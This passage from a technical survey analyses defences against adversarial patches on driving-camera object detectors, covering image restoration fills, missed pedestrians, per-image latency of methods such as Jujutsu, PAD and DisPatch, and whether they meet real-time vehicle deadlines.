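Regenerated content did better than grey in every case, by an average of 5.9 points under attack and 2.7 on clean images. DisPatch's mask tends to include harmless pixels, which grey deletes and regeneration replaces with something similar. This may explain the apparent conflict with the finding that the fill hardly matters for detectors. Regeneration should gain less with a more precise mask. The comparison omits black, which did better than grey in the benchmark.

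In a physical test, Ma and colleagues filmed people wearing printed patches 12 inches square and used 600 frames. Indoors, the attack on YOLOv3 succeeded 99% of the time without a defence, 24% with NutNet's grey fill and 20% with DisPatch. DisPatch beat NutNet by 1 to 7 percentage points in all six combinations of detector and setting. That is a small gain for running a diffusion model, and the fill may not account for all of it, because the two defences also locate patches differently.

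A fill can cause false detections in an appearing attack. In examples from the APRICOT photographs, PAD located every patch, but Faster R-CNN and SSD still mistook some of the black fills for objects. Across three detectors, PAD reduced the attacker's success rate for the chosen object to 1.7%, but the detectors still reported some wrong object at the patch 33.8% of the time. That second rate was 24.8% with DisPatch and 25.0% with NutNet. PAD got a perfect result on the benchmark's appearing test because the test counted only false detections of people.

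### Road users that vanish or appear

A restored image looks complete even when its contents are wrong. If the patch hid a pedestrian and the restoration fills the area with road, the planning software may not slow the vehicle. A black rectangle would show where information is missing.

The nearest evidence of erased road users comes from *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2024), which extends DIFFender to infrared images. The test used 128 selected images in which the detector recognised a pedestrian with high confidence. After the original DIFFender processed the clean versions, YOLOv3 missed the pedestrian in 54 of them (42.2%). A version adapted to infrared reduced this to nine (7.0%). Faster R-CNN missed the pedestrian in 5.5% of the images processed by the adapted version.

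The adaptation includes a prompt element, learned from ten infrared pictures, that keeps the generated content in an infrared style. Without it, YOLOv3 missed 22.7% of the pedestrians. Adding it only to localisation reduced this to 19.5%, and adding it only to restoration reduced it to 14.8%. Poor fills therefore seem to have caused some of the misses, though these results don't fully separate the effect of poor fills from that of bad masks. A missed pedestrian may also still be visible in the picture but have a score below the 0.5 threshold.

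The adapted defence cut the success rate of one infrared patch on YOLOv3 from 84.4% to 14.8%, a gain of 69.6 points on attacked images, but lost 7.0 points on clean ones. It therefore saves more detections than it loses only if more than about 9% of images contain such an attack (7.0 / (69.6 + 7.0)). The share on ordinary roads is presumably far lower. This calculation assumes that these easily recognised pedestrians are typical.

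Results in visible light also suggest that these defences can impair detection. When Zheng and colleagues ran DIFFender on clean photographs, the detector DDETR's AP for people fell from 92.23 to 76.31. They had to rebuild parts of the defence because its published code was incomplete, so the original might do better. Ma and colleagues found that DisPatch performed worse with 32-pixel cells, and suggest that a cell can cover a whole small object, which inpainting then removes. A distant pedestrian could be small enough to be removed this way, so Ma and colleagues' claim that replacing harmless areas doesn't degrade them is too strong.

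The way inpainting works suggests that a generator could also make the opposite error and invent a road user. The model fills a hole with content that suits the surroundings, so on a busy pavement it could add a person. In an empty lane, it is more likely to fill the hole with more empty lane, even if the patch covered a child. Both risks should grow with the size of the hole, because the visible pixels constrain its contents less. A defence could reduce the danger by passing its mask to the planning software along with the restored image, so that the car treats the filled area as unseen.

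## Where the running time goes

Detection can account for most of the delay, even though many detect-then-restore defences use a generative network to restore the image. In Jujutsu, finding the suspect region takes nearly all of the time on a typical image, and PAD takes about half a minute per image without restoring anything. The total delay depends on how long each stage takes, how often it runs and which stages have to wait for others.

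### The mean and the worst case

Let T_d be the time that every image spends in detection. It covers the model's first run, localisation and the detection decision. Let T_r be the extra time that a flagged image spends on masking, restoration and the model's second run. With gating, the mean time per image is

mean time = T_d + q × T_r

where q is the share of images that the defence flags. This share includes attacked images and false alarms:

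q = (a × recall) + ((1 − a) × FPR)

Here *a* is the share of incoming images that contain a patch (the attack rate), and recall is the share of those images that the defence flags.

Suppose detection takes 20 ms, restoration takes 100 ms, and one image in 1,000 contains a patch. If the detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%, the fraction of images sent to restoration is q = 0.00095 + 0.01998, or about 2.1%. The mean time per image is then 20 + 0.021 × 100 = 22.1 ms, compared with 120 ms if every image went through restoration. More than 95% of the flagged images are clean, so when attacks are rare, the false positive rate largely determines how often restoration runs.

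Gating doesn't speed up processing of flagged images, which include nearly all the attacked ones. Each still takes 20 + 100 = 120 ms. A physical patch tends to stay in view for many frames, during which the attack rate is close to 1 and the mean latency rises to about 115 ms. A defence can therefore have a low mean latency over a day's driving and still be slow throughout an attack.

### Stages that have to wait

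Most of Jujutsu's stages must run in sequence because each needs the output of an earlier one, so their times add up however many processors are available. The classifier has to label the photograph before SmoothGrad can compute a saliency map showing which pixels support that label. Jujutsu uses the map to place a box, then uses the box's contents to make the two composite images for the transplant test. If the classifier gives both composites the original label, PICNet fills the masked region, and the classifier then labels the repaired image.

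Some of the work inside a stage can run in parallel. The classifier can process the two composites as one batch because they don't depend on each other, and it can do the same with the noisy copies that SmoothGrad uses. Jujutsu can also find the least salient point of each held-out image in advance, because that point doesn't depend on the incoming photograph.

A defender could start restoration as soon as the box is in place, without waiting for the transplant test. This would shorten the worst case slightly, but PICNet would then have to run on every image, which gating is meant to avoid.

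### Jujutsu's detection time

Chen and colleagues timed Jujutsu on ImageNet photographs using one NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card and averaged five runs. The undefended classifier took 5.56 ms per image, and Jujutsu's detection stage took 345.7 ms, about 62 times as long. SmoothGrad, which used 15 noisy copies of each image, took 340 ms of that. The remaining 5.7 ms is only slightly longer than one run of the classifier, so filtering the map, placing the box and pasting its contents take very little time.

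Each noisy copy takes 340 / 15 = 22.7 ms, about four times as long as an ordinary classification. The classifier has to run forwards to produce a score, then backwards to find how each pixel affects that score. Chen and colleagues describe the 15 copies as iterations, which suggests that they ran one after another. Processing them as a batch might be faster if the graphics card has spare capacity.

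The running time also depends on the number of copies. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues reduced it from 50 to 5 to save time. At 22.7 ms each, 50 copies would take about 1.13 seconds and 5 would take 113 ms. They found that 5 copies still revealed all the salient features, so using fewer copies looks like an easy way to save time, but they don't report Jujutsu's detection rate with so few. Even with 5 copies, detection would take about 119 ms, or 21 times as long as the undefended classifier.

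The transplant test takes little time because it uses only two held-out images. SentiNet uses 100, each tested once with the suspect region and once with noise. If it ran the same classifier on those 200 composites one at a time, the test alone would take about 1.1 seconds.

At 345.7 ms per image, one card can process about 2.9 images a second. Seven cards could raise throughput enough to keep up with a camera that produces 20 images a second, but, as with APEX on eight cards, the extra hardware would not reduce latency. Each result would still take at least 345.7 ms to arrive.

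### The estimate of 5.93 ms

Chen and colleagues suggest replacing SmoothGrad with another saliency method, which they describe as 1,456 times faster. According to them, it needs only one forward pass through a few of the network's layers. They estimate that detection would then take

5.7 + 340 / 1,456 = 5.7 + 0.23 = 5.93 ms

or 6.7% longer than the undefended classifier. This is a calculation, not a measurement, and it depends on three assumptions.

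They assume the substitute map would find patches as reliably as SmoothGrad does, but do not report testing Jujutsu with it. The speed-up also depends on the network, the hardware and the number of noisy copies SmoothGrad uses, so it might be different in Jujutsu.

The estimate also assumes that the classifier can process the original photograph and both composites in the time it takes to process one image. This may be reasonable on a powerful graphics card that a single photograph doesn't fully occupy. A smaller computer in a vehicle, or a card already busy with other tasks, might take longer.

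The third assumption is that the composites are ready before the classifier has labelled the original photograph, so that the photograph and the composites can share a batch. This isn't possible with SmoothGrad, which needs the label to produce its map. The substitute would have to produce its map without the label, and that map might highlight a prominent object as well as the pixels responsible for the attacker's label.

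The table shows how the estimate changes when an assumption fails. The times in all but the first two rows are calculated here from Chen and colleagues' figures.

| Conditions | Detection time |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad with 15 copies, as measured | 345.7 ms |
| Substitute map, with all three images in one batch | 5.93 ms |
| Same, but with a speed-up of 100 instead of 1,456 | 9.1 ms |
| Substitute map that needs the label first | 11.5 ms |
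| Substitute map, with the three images processed one at a time | 17.1 ms |

All four estimates are far below 345.7 ms, so a faster saliency map would help even if these assumptions were too optimistic. But if the map needs the label, detection takes about twice as long as the undefended classifier, and the overhead is 107% instead of 6.7%.

### Restoration and false alarms

Chen and colleagues plot the mean mitigation time, which includes PICNet and the final comparison of labels, against the share of images that are attacked. The mean is under 7.6 ms when that share is below 1%. They don't give the time for restoring a single image.

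The time per restoration depends on what this mean includes. If the plot includes restoration time only for attacked images, a mean of 7.6 ms at an attack rate of 1% implies 7.6 / 0.01 = 760 ms per restoration. If it also includes false alarms, about 5% of images are restored, and the figure is about 154 ms. If the 7.6 ms includes the classifier's original 5.56 ms, these figures fall to 204 and 41 ms. One restoration could therefore take from about 41 to 760 ms, which puts the total time for a flagged image at roughly 0.39 to 1.1 seconds.

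Restoration adds little to the mean running time on clean images. The transplant test wrongly flags 4.02% of clean ImageNet images, so restoration adds an average of between 1.7 and 31 ms to the 345.7 ms for detection. Gating already avoids most of the restoration time, so a faster inpainting network would make little further difference. If detection took 5.93 ms instead, the mean would be between 7.6 and 36.5 ms, and at the upper end, needless restorations would account for more than four-fifths of it.

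The relevant FPR for running time is that of the transplant test. Jujutsu's final FPR on ImageNet is only 1.74% because it withdraws some false alarms after restoring the image, when the restoration has already taken time. A camera that produces 20 images a second produces 72,000 in an hour. If 4.02% of them failed the transplant test, Jujutsu would carry out about 2,900 needless restorations, compared with about 1,250 if calculated from the final FPR.

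This calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast for a car, because Jujutsu doesn't protect object detectors and ImageNet photographs aren't consecutive video frames. The FPR also varies greatly with the type of picture. The same calculation gives about 6,300 needless restorations with the FPR from ImageNette, 370 with that from Place365 and none with that from CelebA. On video, false alarms would probably come in runs, because an object that fails the test in one frame is likely to fail it in the next.

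One extension of Jujutsu slows the worst case, and another removes the benefit of gating. The version for several patches handles them one at a time, so three patches require four rounds of detection, or about 1.4 seconds, plus three restorations. The rounds cannot overlap, because each later round starts from the image repaired in the one before. To handle untargeted attacks, Chen and colleagues dropped the transplant test, so every image went through restoration and q rose to 1.

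### Timings from the benchmark

Zheng and colleagues benchmarked defences for object detectors and measured how long each one took per 416 by 416 pixel image.

| Defence | Time per image | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 44 ms | Segmentation network and shape completion |
| Ad-YOLO | 62 ms | Object detector with a "patch" class |
| NutNet | 71 ms | Autoencoder |
| Zmask | 417 ms | Analysis of activity inside the network |
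| NAPGuard | 459 ms | Separate patch detector |
| LGS | 832 ms | Gradients in small blocks |
| Jedi | 3,419 ms | Entropy, autoencoder and inpainting |
| PAD | about 30,000 ms | Two heat maps and SAM |

A slower defence doesn't necessarily protect better. NutNet and PAD protected detectors almost equally well against hiding attacks, but PAD took more than 400 times as long. SAC was the fastest but gave much weaker protection.

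Apart from DIFFender, a slow diffusion-based defence left out of the table, the three slowest defences all rely on hand-chosen statistics. This is probably because neural networks run on software that uses graphics cards efficiently, while research code for gradients or entropy may loop over small areas of the image one at a time. If so, much of the delay comes from the code and could be reduced without changing the method. Jedi's time also includes an autoencoder and inpainting, so entropy may not be the main cause of its delay.

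Ad-YOLO's 62 ms probably overstates the running time of the original design, which finds both people and patches in one run. To compare the defences fairly, Zheng and colleagues turned Ad-YOLO's patch boxes into masks, filled them and passed the repaired image to the detector under test. In this setup Ad-YOLO is a separate first stage, so its run is added to the detector's own.

The certified defence ObjectSeeker systematically covers the places where a patch could be. Zheng and colleagues report that the computation grows exponentially with the number of patches. ObjectSeeker runs this computation on clean images too, because its guarantee can't depend on first detecting an attack.

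### Why PAD is so slow

Jing and colleagues give no running times in the main text of *PAD*, and Zheng and colleagues don't break down the 30 seconds by stage. PAD's design suggests that two stages could account for most of that time.

PAD builds its mutual-information map by comparing each window of the image with up to four neighbours. If the window moves one pixel at a time across a 416-by-416-pixel image, there are about 173,000 positions and, since each comparison serves two windows, about 346,000 comparisons. Each comparison requires counting how often every pair of pixel values occurs. At a tenth of a millisecond per comparison, which is plausible for unoptimised code, the map would take about 35 seconds. Moving the window eight pixels at a time would reduce this to about 5,400 comparisons and half a second. These figures depend on assumed settings, but they show how much the step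 size could affect the running time.

The other is the Segment Anything Model (SAM). Zheng and colleagues used a large version, ViT-L. Its encoder runs only once per image, but its decoder processes all 1,024 grid points and can produce up to 3,072 candidate masks. A graphics card can process many points together, so this stage probably takes less time than a slow mutual-information loop.

The remaining stages should be much faster. Recompressing a small image as a JPEG is routine, even at several quality settings, erosion and dilation are simple filters, and black fill takes almost no time. APEX keeps both SAM and the mutual-information comparison and takes 7 to 9 seconds per image, which is faster than PAD but still slow.

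PAD has fewer dependencies between stages than Jujutsu. The two heat maps and SAM's masks all come directly from the original image, so PAD could compute them in parallel. The delay would then be close to the time of the slowest of the three, instead of their sum. This would save little time if the mutual-information map took most of the 30 seconds.

PAD also has no detection decision, so clean images go through the same stages as attacked ones. A defender could add a partial gate by skipping SAM whenever the clean-up leaves nothing in the heat map. But the defender would still have to compute both maps for every image, so this would save much time only if SAM is the slow stage. *Saliuitl* uses gating to avoid unnecessary restoration.

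### Diffusion models

Diffusion models are slow because they remove noise in steps, and each step starts from the result of the one before. The steps can't run in parallel, so more steps mean a longer delay.

DisPatch reduces this running time by working on a compressed version of the image, using a sampling method that needs only five steps, and running its two checkerboard passes in parallel. Ma and colleagues measured 0.28 seconds for regeneration and 0.04 seconds for rectification on an NVIDIA A100 graphics card. The total of 0.32 seconds doesn't include the object detector. Every image takes this long because DisPatch has to regenerate it before it can look for a patch.

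If the 0.28 seconds were divided equally among the five steps, each would take 56 ms. Using only one step would therefore still take about 96 ms, including rectification. The real figure would probably be higher, because part of the 0.28 seconds is spent compressing and decompressing the image, which takes the same time regardless of the number of steps. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may be a problem for driving, and recommend DisPatch for tasks such as analysing surveillance video after an event.

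They also tried replacing the diffusion model with a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild hidden parts of an image. In a small test with YOLOv3, mAP fell by about 1% and average recall by 2%, which suggests that a diffusion model isn't essential to the method. They give no running time for this version.

DIFFender's running time is easier to limit, because it runs the full sequence of denoising steps only on images in which it finds a patch. Searching for a patch still takes six single-step runs of the diffusion model on every image, two for each of its three comparisons. The six runs are independent of one another if each starts from its own noisy copy of the image.

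DiffPure also has to process every image. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Beyond Crash* that it takes about 200 ms per frame. They were studying how patches on the back of one car can steer a self-driving car behind it, and gave this figure as a reason not to test DiffPure. They don't describe measuring it themselves, so the figure is best treated as a rough indication.

### Why published timings disagree

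Some of the differences come from what each measurement includes. Chen and colleagues count the classifier's run on the original photograph as part of Jujutsu's detection time. Ma and colleagues leave out the object detector's time. Zheng and colleagues call their measure inference time per image, which leaves unclear whether it includes the detector. These choices hardly matter for a defence that takes 30 seconds, but they could change the result considerably for one that takes 44 ms.

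Published running times for PAD differ by a factor of at least two. Zheng and colleagues report about 30 seconds per image, while Ma and colleagues report more than a minute, despite using an A100. Ma and colleagues' time could be longer if they ran PAD on larger versions of the INRIA photographs, which contain more windows to compare. A faster graphics card would also make little difference if the slow part of the code ran on the CPU.

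The gap is much wider for local gradient smoothing (LGS). Zheng and colleagues measured 832 ms, while Sun and colleagues found that it added 10.7 ms per frame, about 78 times less. Different hardware may explain part of the gap, as Sun and colleagues ran their live simulations on an RTX 3090. Image size probably doesn't explain it, because their simulated camera produced frames of 1,920 by 960 pixels, more than ten times as many pixels as the benchmark's images. However, they may have shrunk the frames before applying LGS.

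The two groups also ran different versions of LGS. The original works on overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels, and Zheng and colleagues changed how it fills the areas it finds. Sun and colleagues used a window of only 3 pixels, selected areas above the 98th percentile and applied a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. Operations like these can run over a whole image at once, which would be much faster than handling overlapping blocks one by one.

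The faster version may also do very little. Sun and colleagues set the blur's standard deviation to 0.2 and its width to 3 pixels. If the standard deviation is in pixels, as is usual, the weight of an adjacent pixel relative to the central one is

exp(−1² / (2 × 0.2²)) = exp(−12.5) ≈ 0.000004

Each pixel therefore keeps almost exactly its original value. This fits their finding that gradients in the patch were still 10.3 times as strong as in the surrounding background after LGS. The 10.7 ms shows that a program can search a frame for strong gradients quickly, but it doesn't show how long LGS takes to suppress the patch as originally designed.

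## What a driving system can afford

A camera running at 20 Hz delivers a frame every 50 ms. To keep up, the car has to detect objects, find its lane, plan and steer within that time, so a patch defence can use only the time left over from these tasks. In *Beyond Planning* (2026), perception takes about 16 ms of each 50 ms cycle, which leaves at most 34 ms for everything else. SAC, the fastest defence in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, took 44 ms per image.

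Some systems allow more time. *AutoCast* (2021) puts the minimum sensor rate for autonomous vehicles at 10 frames a second, and its pipeline takes about 80 ms from start to finish. In *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), perception accounted for 74% of the computing system's response time, which rose more steeply once LiDAR (laser ranging) perception took longer than 100 ms. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) allows much longer, giving large driving models 1.2 seconds to deliver each plan to a real vehicle. Jujutsu's detection stage, at 345.7 ms, would take up 29% of that time, but it is nearly seven times as long as a 50 ms frame.

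### Delay as distance

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car travels 1.5 m during one 50 ms frame. The table lists distances calculated the same way for running times from the previous section.

| Defence | Delay | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 30 m/s | Frames at 20 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS, fast version | 10.7 ms | 0.15 m | 0.3 m | 0.2 |
| SAC | 44 ms | 0.6 m | 1.3 m | 0.9 |
| DisPatch | 320 ms | 4.4 m | 9.6 m | 6.4 |
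| Jujutsu, detection only | 345.7 ms | 4.8 m | 10.4 m | 6.9 |
| Jedi | 3,419 ms | 47 m | 103 m | 68 |
| PAD | about 30 s | 417 m | 900 m | 600 |

Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s brakes at 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. It needs 30² / (2 × 7) = 64.3 m to stop. If it starts braking 10.4 m later, it is still moving at √(2 × 7 × 10.4) = 12.1 m/s, or 43 km/h, when it reaches the point where it would have stopped.

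Computers small enough for a vehicle may take longer. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the detector YOLO-small on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer, at 66.9 images a second, or about 15 ms per image. They report that LGS takes 1.1 times as long as the undefended detector, SAC 5.6 times and the certified defence ObjectSeeker 96.6 times. If those ratios hold on the Jetson, the times are about 16 ms, 84 ms and 1.4 seconds, and SAC would no longer fit into a 50 ms frame.

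### A steady stream of late results

Pipelining can maintain the frame rate, but it does not reduce latency. A 350 ms defence split into seven 50 ms stages can work on seven frames at once and output a repaired image every 50 ms, but each image still shows the road as it was 350 ms earlier.

A controller can partly compensate for slow perception. *Beyond Planning* tested driving at reduced perception rates with 0.1 seconds of latency. Driving performance collapsed at 5 Hz when the controller held its last command until the next perception result arrived. The driving score barely depended on the perception rate once a fast path, taking less than 0.5 ms, updated the command between results.

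Correcting for latency helps a car stay in its lane, because the car knows how far it has moved since the picture was taken. The car can also extrapolate the path of a pedestrian it has already detected, who walks about half a metre in 350 ms. It cannot correct for a pedestrian it has not yet detected.

### Deadlines and the slowest case

A hard deadline applies to every frame, so a low average latency doesn't satisfy it. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) argues that designing for the average case is unsafe and designing for a fixed worst case is too pessimistic. It recommends working with the probability that the response time exceeds a given value.

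The gated defence in the previous section's example takes 22.1 ms on average but 120 ms for a flagged image. It would meet a 50 ms deadline on most ordinary frames but miss it during an attack.

AdROD has the same weakness. It generates up to ten randomised copies of a detector and combines their results, without repairing the image. Its on-demand version, AdROD-II, runs the copies one after another when a tracked object suddenly vanishes, and stops as soon as one of them finds the object. Under attack it averaged 13.9 images a second, or about 72 ms each, which is within the 100 ms perception deadline that Wu and colleagues take from earlier work. But by their timing formula, a frame that needs all ten copies takes 13.1 times as long as the undefended detector. On the Jetson that is roughly 196 ms, almost twice the deadline.

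Whether a system meets a latency limit also depends on what the timer covers. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, the driving model DriveVA met the 1.2-second limit when the timer covered only the model's own computation, but exceeded it on every plan when the timer also covered getting the input to the model and publishing the plan. A defence's published running time can therefore rule it out for a vehicle, but can't show that it is fast enough.

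### ARES and schedulability

Certifiably robust object detection is too slow to run all the time and still meet deadlines. *ARES* (Park, Baek and Lee, 2025) therefore uses a fast detector with little protection by default and switches to the slow, robust one when it detects an active attack. A transition manager handles the tasks affected by the switch.

The system comes with a schedulability analysis, a mathematical check that every task will finish by its deadline, given an upper limit on each task's running time. In a textbook version, for tasks that share one processor and have fixed priorities, a task's slowest response R satisfies

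R = C + Σ ⌈R / T_j⌉ × C_j

Here C is the task's own longest running time, and the brackets mean rounding up. The sum covers every higher-priority task, each of which runs for C_j once every T_j.

Suppose object detection takes 20 ms and has a 50 ms deadline, while a more urgent task takes 15 ms every 40 ms. The worst-case response time for detection is 20 + 15 = 35 ms. Adding a 10 ms defence increases detection to 30 ms, so the urgent task can interrupt it twice and the worst-case response time rises to 30 + 2 × 15 = 60 ms. The processor still has spare time on average, but the extra 10 ms of work delays the worst-case result by 25 ms and detection misses its deadline.

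*ARES* also has to account for the switch between detectors, and it assigns priorities optimally. Its guarantee concerns timing. If the system doesn't detect an attack, it keeps using the fast detector, and the robust detector's certificate doesn't protect the car.

*ARES* ran at up to 8.9 times the baseline's frame rate. The gain from switching between a fast detector and a robust one depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose the baseline always runs the robust detector, which takes ten times as long as the fast one. If a share p of the frames arrives during attacks, the gain is 10 / (1 + 9p). That gives 8.9 when p is 1.4%, 1.8 when p is one half, and no gain under continuous attack. The 8.9-fold gain therefore doesn't mean that the robust detector itself is faster. In a separate test on randomly generated task sets, *ARES* improved schedulability by 40.8 to 62.9%, measured by how many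 sets passed the analysis.

### When the defence overruns

A system that can't rule out overruns needs a procedure for handling them. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* calls for detecting that a result will be late while the car still has time to move to a safe state.

Dropping the late frame works for an isolated delay, but a patch tends to stay in view, so the next frame will probably be late too. If ten frames in a row are dropped at 30 m/s, the car travels 15 m on old information.

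Using the unrepaired image when the defence runs late lets the car meet its deadline, but the patch can then fool the detector. An attacker therefore only has to make the defence slow. Slowing perception is a known form of attack, and *Can't Slow Me Down* (2025) trains object detectors to resist it. On a Jetson Orin NX, its training method restored the speed of a detector under attack from 13 frames a second (77 ms per frame) to 43.

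Tracking can bridge a gap in detection if the detector found the object before the gap began. Wu and colleagues drove a camera towards a stop sign with a printed patch. The patch had no effect from 20 to 12 m away, hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m, and hid it in every frame between 8 and 4 m. A tracker could have carried the earlier detections forward, but there are no earlier detections when a person wearing a patch steps out from behind a van.

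A rough answer may be enough if it arrives in time. KAUST's *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles Architecture* gives the example of a camel on the road, where recognising a "hard object" in time is more useful than identifying the animal too late. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes vision networks that produce an early estimate and refine it if time allows. A patch defence could similarly black out a suspect region at once and restore it only if time remains.

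The car can also brake, which is sensible if the missing object is a pedestrian but dangerous if nothing is there and a lorry is close behind. Waiting for three suspicious frames in a row would prevent many false alarms, but at 20 Hz it would delay braking by up to 150 ms, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 4.5 m.

### Single images from driving cameras

Most tests of patch defences use ordinary photographs of people, but Cao and colleagues tested PAD and NAPGuard on pictures taken from cars, using patches trained on the detector YOLOv2. They count an attack as successful only if at least one pedestrian in the image has no detection box touching them. A box around only the upper body counts as a detection, since the car would still stop for it.

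The table gives the attack's success rate before and after PAD, and NAPGuard's AP at finding the patches, all in per cent.

| Photographs | Average size in pixels | Attack success before PAD | Attack success after PAD | NAPGuard AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA (pedestrians) | 631 × 647 | 23.25 | 18.02 | 99.46 |
| KITTI | 1,234 × 373 | 38.37 | 50.68 | 58.15 |
| BDD100K | 1,280 × 720 | 60.04 | 57.32 | 50.91 |
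| nuImages | 1,600 × 900 | 54.44 | 48.05 | 42.92 |
| A2D2 | 1,920 × 1,208 | 43.12 | 48.40 | 49.73 |

PAD made the attack more successful on KITTI and A2D2. The defence often missed the patch or covered only a small part of it, and sometimes mistook buildings behind the pedestrians for patches. NAPGuard's AP fell by about half on the driving images, where it found nothing or drew boxes that were too small.

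The small size of pedestrians in driving pictures is a more likely explanation for the better INRIA results than training is. In a nuImages picture, PAD's clean-up step probably erases anything narrower than about 34 pixels, which is wider than a patch on many distant pedestrians. Cao and colleagues say both defences did better on INRIA because they had trained on it, but PAD needs no training.

Even on INRIA, PAD removed only about five points. There may have been little more to remove, because in a related test, patches of random noise hid at least one person in 16 to 23% of images.

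Results on stop signs were similarly weak. Wu and colleagues pasted a patch from an attack called SysAdv onto 256 stop signs in COCO photographs. The attack succeeded 72.8% of the time both without a defence and with SAC, 65.5% with Jedi and 52.1% with LGS. Against a smoother version of the patch, Jedi increased the success rate from 37.5% to 48.3%, and LGS increased it to 41.4%. AdROD-I, the continuous version of AdROD, reduced the success rate to 19.5% for the original patch and 15.3% for the smoother one, but AdROD's inventors ran these tests themselves.

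A success rate for separate images doesn't measure how long a pedestrian stays undetected. Cao and colleagues filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h towards a person with a patch printed on a sheet of A4 paper. YOLOv4-tiny missed the person for 69 frames in a row, or 2.3 seconds. With three older patches, the longest gaps were between 0.17 and 0.40 seconds. These runs included no defence, and the detector did not control the car. A defence with a latency of 0.35 seconds could have produced its first result well within the 2.3-second gap, but the shorter gaps would have been over, or nearly over, by then.

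### Tests in which the car reacts

In a closed-loop test, the model's output steers or brakes the car, and the car's movement determines the next image. An error can then accumulate or disappear.

Sun and colleagues ran such a test in CARLA, a driving simulator. A hostile car drove about 12 m ahead of the victim and switched between patches on a rear-mounted screen to steer the victim to a destination the attacker chose. The victim's driving model, TCP, converts camera images and navigation data directly into a planned path. They applied LGS to the images before TCP received them and repeated the attack on 14 routes, each with one intersection.

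LGS takes 10.7 ms per frame, so it fits a 20 Hz cycle if the other tasks leave that much time. The attacker reached his destination on 13 of the 14 routes without LGS and on 9 with it. In four of the five failures with LGS, the victim drifted away only after following 98 to 99% of the attacker's path. On average, the victim followed 92.1% of the attacker's path with LGS and 96.7% without it.

With so few routes, much of the difference could be due to chance. The settings also made the blur so weak that it hardly changed the pixels. The test therefore shows that a fast filter can fit the frame budget yet leave the attack almost intact, but a stronger version of LGS might have done better.

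Wu and colleagues tested in CARLA whether a simulated car would stop at a patched stop sign. The car approached at 20 to 40 km/h, with perception and control both running at 20 Hz. It began to brake only after detecting the sign in three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. Without a defence, its performance worsened rapidly with speed. With AdROD-I, the car missed no stops at any speed, and with AdROD-II it had a rare miss at 40 km/h.

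They then slowed perception while keeping control at 20 Hz. At 20 to 30 km/h, both versions still stopped almost every time. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I still missed no stops, but AdROD-II missed more when perception ran at 5 to 10 Hz, because it had fewer frames to detect that the sign had vanished.

The slower setting is the realistic one for AdROD-I, which processes only 5.4 images a second on the Jetson. However, Wu and colleagues describe lowering the rate but not delaying each result, so the test may make slow defences look better than they are.

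Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, leave the image alone and correct the distance to the obstacle, which is the number the brakes depend on. Their system compares the depth camera's distance d with a LiDAR reading ℓ, adjusted to the same scale, and computes

w = clip[ (|d − ℓ| − τ_low) / (τ_high − τ_low), 0, 1 ]^γ

fused distance = (1 − w) × d + w × d_rep

where d_rep is a repaired distance based on recent measurements, τ_low and τ_high are thresholds, γ sets how sharply the correction comes in, and clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose the camera gives 2.0 m, LiDAR gives 1.2 m, the thresholds are 0.2 and 1.0 m, and γ is 1. Then w is 0.75. If the repaired distance is 1.3 m, the brakes receive 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.75 × 1.3 = 1.48 m. When the two sensors agree, w is zero and the camera's value passes through unchanged.

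They tested this on a model car that had to stop within 0.6 m of a stop sign. It made 30 of 30 stops without an attack, 5 of 30 under attack, and 24 of 30 under attack with the correction. Among successful stops, the mean braking delay was 0.16, 2.65 and 0.19 seconds respectively. (The text describes 10 runs with two stops each, which would make 20 stops per setting, not 30.)

The attack in these trials was unusual because the patch appeared only after the car had detected the sign, lasted between 0.5 and 3 seconds, and covered 90 to 100% of the sign. When the patch covered only 30 or 60%, the car still stopped every time. Almost any opaque cover over at least 90% of a stop sign would hide it, so the trials are better evidence about losing sight of a sign than about adversarial patterns. They do show that a second sensor is useful when little of the object is left to restore.

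*RACF* took an average of 49 ms per frame, including the time to send data to a separate computer and back. Tsai and colleagues consider this real-time operation at about 20 Hz, which allows 50 ms per frame. The average is only 1 ms below that limit, so some frames probably exceeded it.

### Offline review and parallel checks

Sun and colleagues regard about 200 ms per frame as too slow for real-time driving. The distance a car travels in that time supports their view if the car has to wait for the defence before it can use a frame. A slow defence could still be useful for tasks that don't have to wait for its output.

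One such use is reviewing recorded drives, to find patches on a route or explain an unexpected manoeuvre. PAD is slow even for this, and would take 600 hours to process an hour of video at 20 Hz. Checking one frame per second would still take 30 hours, so an operator would have to choose the frames carefully.

The other possibility is a check that runs alongside the normal detector. In *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Metzen and Yatsura (2021) argue that automated driving should include an efficient fail-safe fallback with certified robustness to patches. Their method certified 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in 43 seconds, or 4.3 ms each, but those images are tiny, and certified accuracy was 60%.

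A slower check is of little use at speed. Suppose it takes 320 ms and starts on a new frame whenever it finishes the last one. A patch that appears just after one check starts is not examined until the next, so the result can take 640 ms, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 8.9 m. The printed patch in the outdoor test by Wu and colleagues began to work at about 12 m. The car would have about 3 m left when the result arrived, and it needs almost 14 m to stop.

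The slow check may be more useful for confirming an alarm than for raising one. When a tracked object vanishes abruptly, the car could start braking gently at once, then brake harder or release the brakes depending on the result of the slow check. At 2 m/s², a false alarm that the check clears after 320 ms would slow the car by 0.64 m/s, or about 2.3 km/h.

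## Designs that cut the delay

Finding a patch often takes longer than repairing the image, so most faster designs try to save time on localisation. Some run it only when a quick check fails, while others use a faster method to find the patch. A few change how the model computes its output instead of repairing the image.

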